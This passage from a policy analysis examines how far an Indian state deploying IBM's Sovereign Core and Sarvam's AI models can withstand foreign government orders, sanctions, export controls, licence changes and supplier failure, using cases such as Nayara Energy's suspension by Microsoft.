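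A more remote danger is that the US government orders a company to change its software. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after it found another way in, so no higher court ruled on whether the government could compel this. A secret change to Sovereign Core would be hard to spot among thousands of files, but it would need a way to send data out. Blocking and monitoring outgoing connections is therefore a good defence, and an air-gapped installation has the strongest protection.

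### Sanctions and export controls

The CLOUD Act makes companies disclose data, whereas sanctions and export controls make them stop supplying customers. Sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, companies or governments. Export controls restrict who may receive certain goods, software or technical knowledge. Keeping data away from IBM does not protect against either, because the state would still want updates from IBM.

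The United States is very unlikely to cut off an Indian pensions department's access to American technology, but after India's nuclear tests in 1998 it restricted exports to many Indian organisations, including parts of the space agency and the defence research laboratories. It lifted some of those restrictions only in 2011 and others in January 2025. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide. The order had nothing to do with India's conduct, but Indian customers still lost access to the models.

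Open-source code is safer than a commercial product in such a dispute. American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download, with some exceptions for encryption. A state could therefore keep getting new versions of Kubernetes, though perhaps not of IBM's portal or compliance centre.

### What happened to Nayara Energy

The best Indian test case is Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in Gujarat and thousands of fuel stations. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, owns 49 per cent of it. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara as part of a package against Russia. A few days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to Outlook and Teams. Nayara complained to the Delhi High Court that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to products it had paid for. Microsoft restored the services by the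 end of the month.

Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara, an Indian company. Microsoft, an American one, cut it off in response to European rules, presumably because Microsoft does so much business in Europe. IBM does too. American sanctions nearly applied as well. When the United States sanctioned Rosneft that October, the sanctions automatically covered any company in which Rosneft held at least 50 per cent, and it held about 49 per cent of Nayara.

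If Nayara had kept its email and documents on its own machines, on a platform like Sovereign Core, nothing would have changed on the first morning. Employees would have signed in through a system inside the company's boundary, which no supplier could have shut off. Nayara would also have kept its data, so it would have had time to find another supplier.

A customer under sanctions would have run into trouble within weeks. Its supplier would probably have stopped answering support requests and blocked its access to downloads. When IBM published its August list of security flaws, the customer and any attacker could have read it, but the customer couldn't have got the fixed version from IBM. It could have patched some of the open-source parts itself, but that takes skilled people and might have broken the connections between IBM's components.

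If IBM stopped supplying a state, hardware would fail and subscriptions would run out over a year or two. Software can keep working after its licence ends, but a government department can't comfortably run unlicensed software. A state should therefore negotiate a permanent right to use the last version it received, whatever the reason supply stops.

A different foreign supplier wouldn't necessarily have helped. SUSE, a European company, offers open-source AI infrastructure in India and promises "architectural freedom", according to Deccan Chronicle's *SUSE Drives India's Digital Sovereignty With Open Source AI Infrastructure* (2026). It could reasonably replace IBM's platform in a dispute with the United States, but it would have been worse in Nayara's case because European sanctions bind SUSE directly. An Indian company supporting open-source software would have been more useful, provided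 it didn't depend on Europe for customers or funding.

### Support and licence keys

In May 2026, IBM offered specialist support from local staff only in the European Union, and its list of Indian press releases shows no announcement of an Indian version up to 23 November. Red Hat's description of the European service suggests what India lacks: 24-hour support, provided only by engineers who may legally work in the EU and stay within its 27 member states, and a separate route for difficult cases.

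IBM has many engineers in India and could probably staff a support service there like its European one. A state should ask for this in its contract and have the contract specify who handles the hardest cases, because a fault in IBM's own code may be passed to the developers who wrote it. The European service does not cover catalogue products, so if India got the same terms, a Sarvam model in the catalogue would need its own support agreement.

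Local support keeps foreign staff away from the data, but it does not protect India against American sanctions. IBM's engineers in Bengaluru work for a subsidiary of an American company, and IBM would almost certainly order them to stop providing support if American law required it.

The two entitlement keys, one from IBM and one from Red Hat, are another point of dependence. In IBM's other container products, such a key lets a customer download software from IBM's registry. If Sovereign Core works the same way, losing the key would block new installations and updates but would not stop programs already running. But when a machine fails, the platform starts its containers on another machine, which may have to fetch the software again. A complete local copy in Quay, the platform's image store, would keep such a failure from causing an outage.

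### IBM's open-source pledge

In its May announcement, IBM pointed to a statement of direction that "outlines a commitment to open-source core components of the software foundation". This could mean that IBM will publish the code of its core components, or only that it will keep using components that are already open source, which is roughly what the product does now. Publishing the code would be much more valuable, because an Indian company could then maintain the platform without IBM.

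IBM's usual wording for statements of direction lets it change or withdraw its plans without notice. A buyer should ask which components IBM will publish, when, and under which licence, and put the answers in the contract. The compliance centre and the portal matter most because they are the hardest parts to replace with existing open-source software.

HashiCorp's Vault, which holds the platform's encryption keys, shows how such commitments can change. Vault was open source until August 2023, when HashiCorp moved new versions to a licence that forbids using them in competing products. IBM bought the company in 2025. By then, other developers had continued the last open version, which could not be withdrawn, as OpenBao. A state can use OpenBao instead of Vault, but the community had to take over maintaining the code.

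IBM may also make replacement easier by publishing a white paper on a "reference architecture" for a sovereign AI stack, which it built with Andhra Pradesh, BharatGen and NxtGen. Sandip Patel promised the paper in the October interview with the Press Trust of India, which Business Standard published. Other suppliers could build compatible parts if the paper specifies how the parts connect, but it will be marketing if it mostly names IBM products.

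### Foreign chips

Dependence on foreign chips is the hardest to remove. Sarvam trained its main models on Nvidia processors and runs them on the same brand. According to Dhruvaraj, the company has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and wants 10,000, and it has a $1.5 billion data centre partnership with HCLTech in Odisha. Building in Odisha gives India jobs and control over the site, but the most expensive equipment will still come from abroad.

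In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. The US government could still try again to limit India's computing power.

The risk is much greater for training than for answering calls. Chips a state already owns keep working under a new export rule, and the compressed version of Sarvam's 105B model fits on one workstation card, so a few spare cards could keep a phone service running for years. Nobody can stockpile enough processors to train several generations of models, because newer chips soon make old ones uneconomic.

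In 2021 the Indian government approved ₹76,000 crore to build a domestic semiconductor and display industry, about seven times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The Tata group's large plant in Gujarat is to make chips with features of 28 nanometres and up. These will be useful in cars and appliances but won't replace Nvidia's H100, which uses a 4-nanometre process.

### If Sarvam fails or changes hands

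Sarvam is an Indian company, but it depends on outside investors and couldn't last long on its customers' payments alone. Dhruvaraj puts its total funding since 2023 at close to $349 million and its revenue in the year to March 2026 at ₹45.1 crore, or about $5 million. That revenue was 30 times the previous year's, but investors still value the company at about 300 times its sales.

Sarvam's founders own 38.44 per cent of the company and HCLTech owns 10.46 per cent, a combined stake of just under half. Some of the rest may be foreign-owned, because American venture capital firms such as Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed backed the company early on. Nvidia and the three investors who joined it in August would together hold about 5 per cent at the current valuation. That is too little to control Sarvam by itself, though investors often negotiate a veto over a sale. Nvidia has more influence as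 a supplier of chips.

What a government could keep after a failure or a sale depends on the licence of each model:

- **Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B.** The state keeps every version it has downloaded and can run it, adapt it or hire someone else to do so. It doesn't get the training data, so it couldn't rebuild the models from the beginning.
- **Saaras, Bulbul and Sarvam Vision.** The state keeps only what its contract allows. Sarvam's hosted versions could close at short notice, or a new owner could raise the price.
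- **Sarvam Translate.** Anyone can download it, but Sarvam built it from Google's Gemma 3. Google's terms for Gemma 3 also cover models that others derive from it, and Google can end the rights of a user who breaks them.

A new owner could stop publishing weights, as HashiCorp stopped publishing open-source versions of Vault. The old models would still work but would gradually fall behind, although a benefits service can handle new rules by including those rules with each question. The speech models, Saaras and Bulbul, are the more urgent problem. Before relying on them, a state should ask Sarvam to deposit working copies with a third party, who would release them if the company closed, changed hands or withdrew the models.

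The government could also reduce the risk by being a reliable customer. Maharashtra budgeted ₹5.63 crore for the first year of Sarvam's AI workspace, an eighth of the company's revenue last year. A few contracts of that size, with clear targets, might do more than another memorandum to keep a domestic supplier in business.

### Whether partial control is enough

Some Indians think the country needs to go much further than a platform like this. Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, argued in 2025 that India depends on others not only for apps but also for operating systems, chips and the factories that make them, and called for a ten-year national mission for "tech resilience". Ajay Srivastava of the Global Trade Research Initiative, a Delhi think tank, wanted a "Digital Swaraj Mission" with an Indian cloud and an Indian operating system. (*Swaraj*, self-rule, was a central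 demand of India's independence movement.) By that standard, IBM's platform running on Nvidia's chips is still a mostly American system, even with Sarvam's Indian models.

Patel has used the same word for IBM's product, telling the Press Trust of India that "digital swaraj" is becoming real with Bharat Core and its connectors to Indian systems, according to the interview in Business Standard. Connecting to Aadhaar makes the platform more useful in India, but it doesn't change who writes the updates. Vivek Raghavan, one of Sarvam's founders, has also accepted foreign partners. In November, Sarvam agreed to supply models for a code-hosting service from Entire, a company founded by GitHub's former chief executive, and Raghavan said Indian enterprises would keep local control over code and AI infrastructure, according to Prokerala's *India gets agent-native git forge* (2026). All of these men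 except Srivastava have something to sell, including Vembu, whose company Zoho competes with Microsoft.

IBM argues for partial control as a matter of principle. In IBM's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, Ana Paula de Jesus Assis, who chairs its business in Europe, Asia and Africa, recommends "selective sovereignty", which means having enough authority where it matters most without paying for independence everywhere. The report *From promise to power* (2026) describes India as building an architecture that keeps "core intelligence local" while staying connected to global networks. IBM's *AI To Power India Next Economic Leap* reports that, in a survey of 1,500 Indian executives, including heads of government departments, 68 per cent favour an "ecosystem-oriented approach" to adopting AI. That figure is weak support for buying a particular foreign platform, because few people would oppose such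 a broadly described approach.

Speakers at the Global Technology Summit in December also wanted more control and resilience without cutting countries off from foreign technology, according to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026). One speaker, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, works for Anthropic, whose Indian customers had lost access to its newest models six months earlier without having any say. Relying on foreign technology works much better for a country that has an alternative to switch to.

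Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of Aadhaar, has made the strongest Indian case for using foreign technology. In 2024 he said that India should leave building huge models to Silicon Valley and focus on using AI to solve its own problems. Waiting for an all-Indian system would delay help for people who need it now. An Indian processor in 2035 is no use to a widow who needs help with her pension this winter, and she may lose money if a weaker Indian model misreads the rules.

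The critics are right that partial control can become an excuse for not seeking more. If departments treat the label "sovereign" as proof that the problem is solved, they may stop funding alternatives. Money spent on IBM subscriptions also can't go to an Indian company that supports open-source software. India is unusually well placed to build such companies, since its IT industry employs more than five million people, many of whom already work with Linux and Kubernetes.

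How much control India needs over a system depends on what would happen if the supplier withdrew. Partial control is probably enough for a complaints line, because it could run for months on old software while the state found a replacement, and people could still visit an office. A system that pays pensions needs a tested substitute ready, because some families would go hungry if they missed a month's payment. The armed forces have to plan for a conflict in which several foreign suppliers withdraw at once, so they have a much stronger reason to pay for Indian versions, even inferior ones.

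### IBM's survey on proving control

In November, IBM surveyed companies for its Digital Sovereignty Index. According to IBM's summary, 88 per cent of Indian respondents were highly confident that they could demonstrate sovereign control, but only 35 per cent reported evidence that reached the top level. The worldwide figures were 82 and 26 per cent (IBM, 2026).

The index covers AI, technology, operations and data. For each area, IBM asked companies about six kinds of evidence relating to their most difficult incident: who was responsible, what happened, whether controls worked, how the company responded, whether it could justify its decisions, and whether it could change provider. Companies reported both their confidence and their evidence themselves, and IBM's headline figures don't include the number of Indian respondents.

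The two numbers behind what IBM calls an "overconfidence gap" measure different things. The top level requires what *In the AI era, control is not enough* (Gibson, 2026) describes as "more comprehensive, well-integrated evidence". A company in the level below may have adequate evidence and good reason to be confident. Some of the 53-point gap in India is probably real overconfidence, but the survey can't show how much.

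IBM also benefits from the result. Its *The Digital Sovereignty Index* (2026) invites readers to "uncover critical control gaps" in their own organisations, and IBM's Sovereign Core is a product for closing them. *IBM And The Converging Forces Reshaping Enterprise AI*, from the research firm Forrester, describes digital sovereignty as IBM's "structural tailwind". IBM's interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating how badly Indian organisations need the platform.

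*Digital sovereignty leaves enterprises chasing their own audit trails* (Pogorelec, 2026) found that only 33 per cent of companies surveyed worldwide said they could fully and credibly show, in their hardest incident, that they could replace a provider, model or system and keep working. Government restrictions, including export controls and sanctions, had affected 30 per cent of respondents in the past three years. That category is broad, but the figure suggests that such problems aren't limited to Russian-owned refineries.

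A state could spend a weekend testing whether it can run the system without IBM and Sarvam, using a copy with invented records. Its staff would block every outside connection, switch off one machine and check whether the platform recovers without IBM's registry. They would then restore the backups on a plain Kubernetes cluster, replace Sarvam-105B with Gemma and Saaras with IndicConformer, and run a few hundred test calls. IBM's and Sarvam's engineers should not help, and the staff should record every question they would have needed to ask them.
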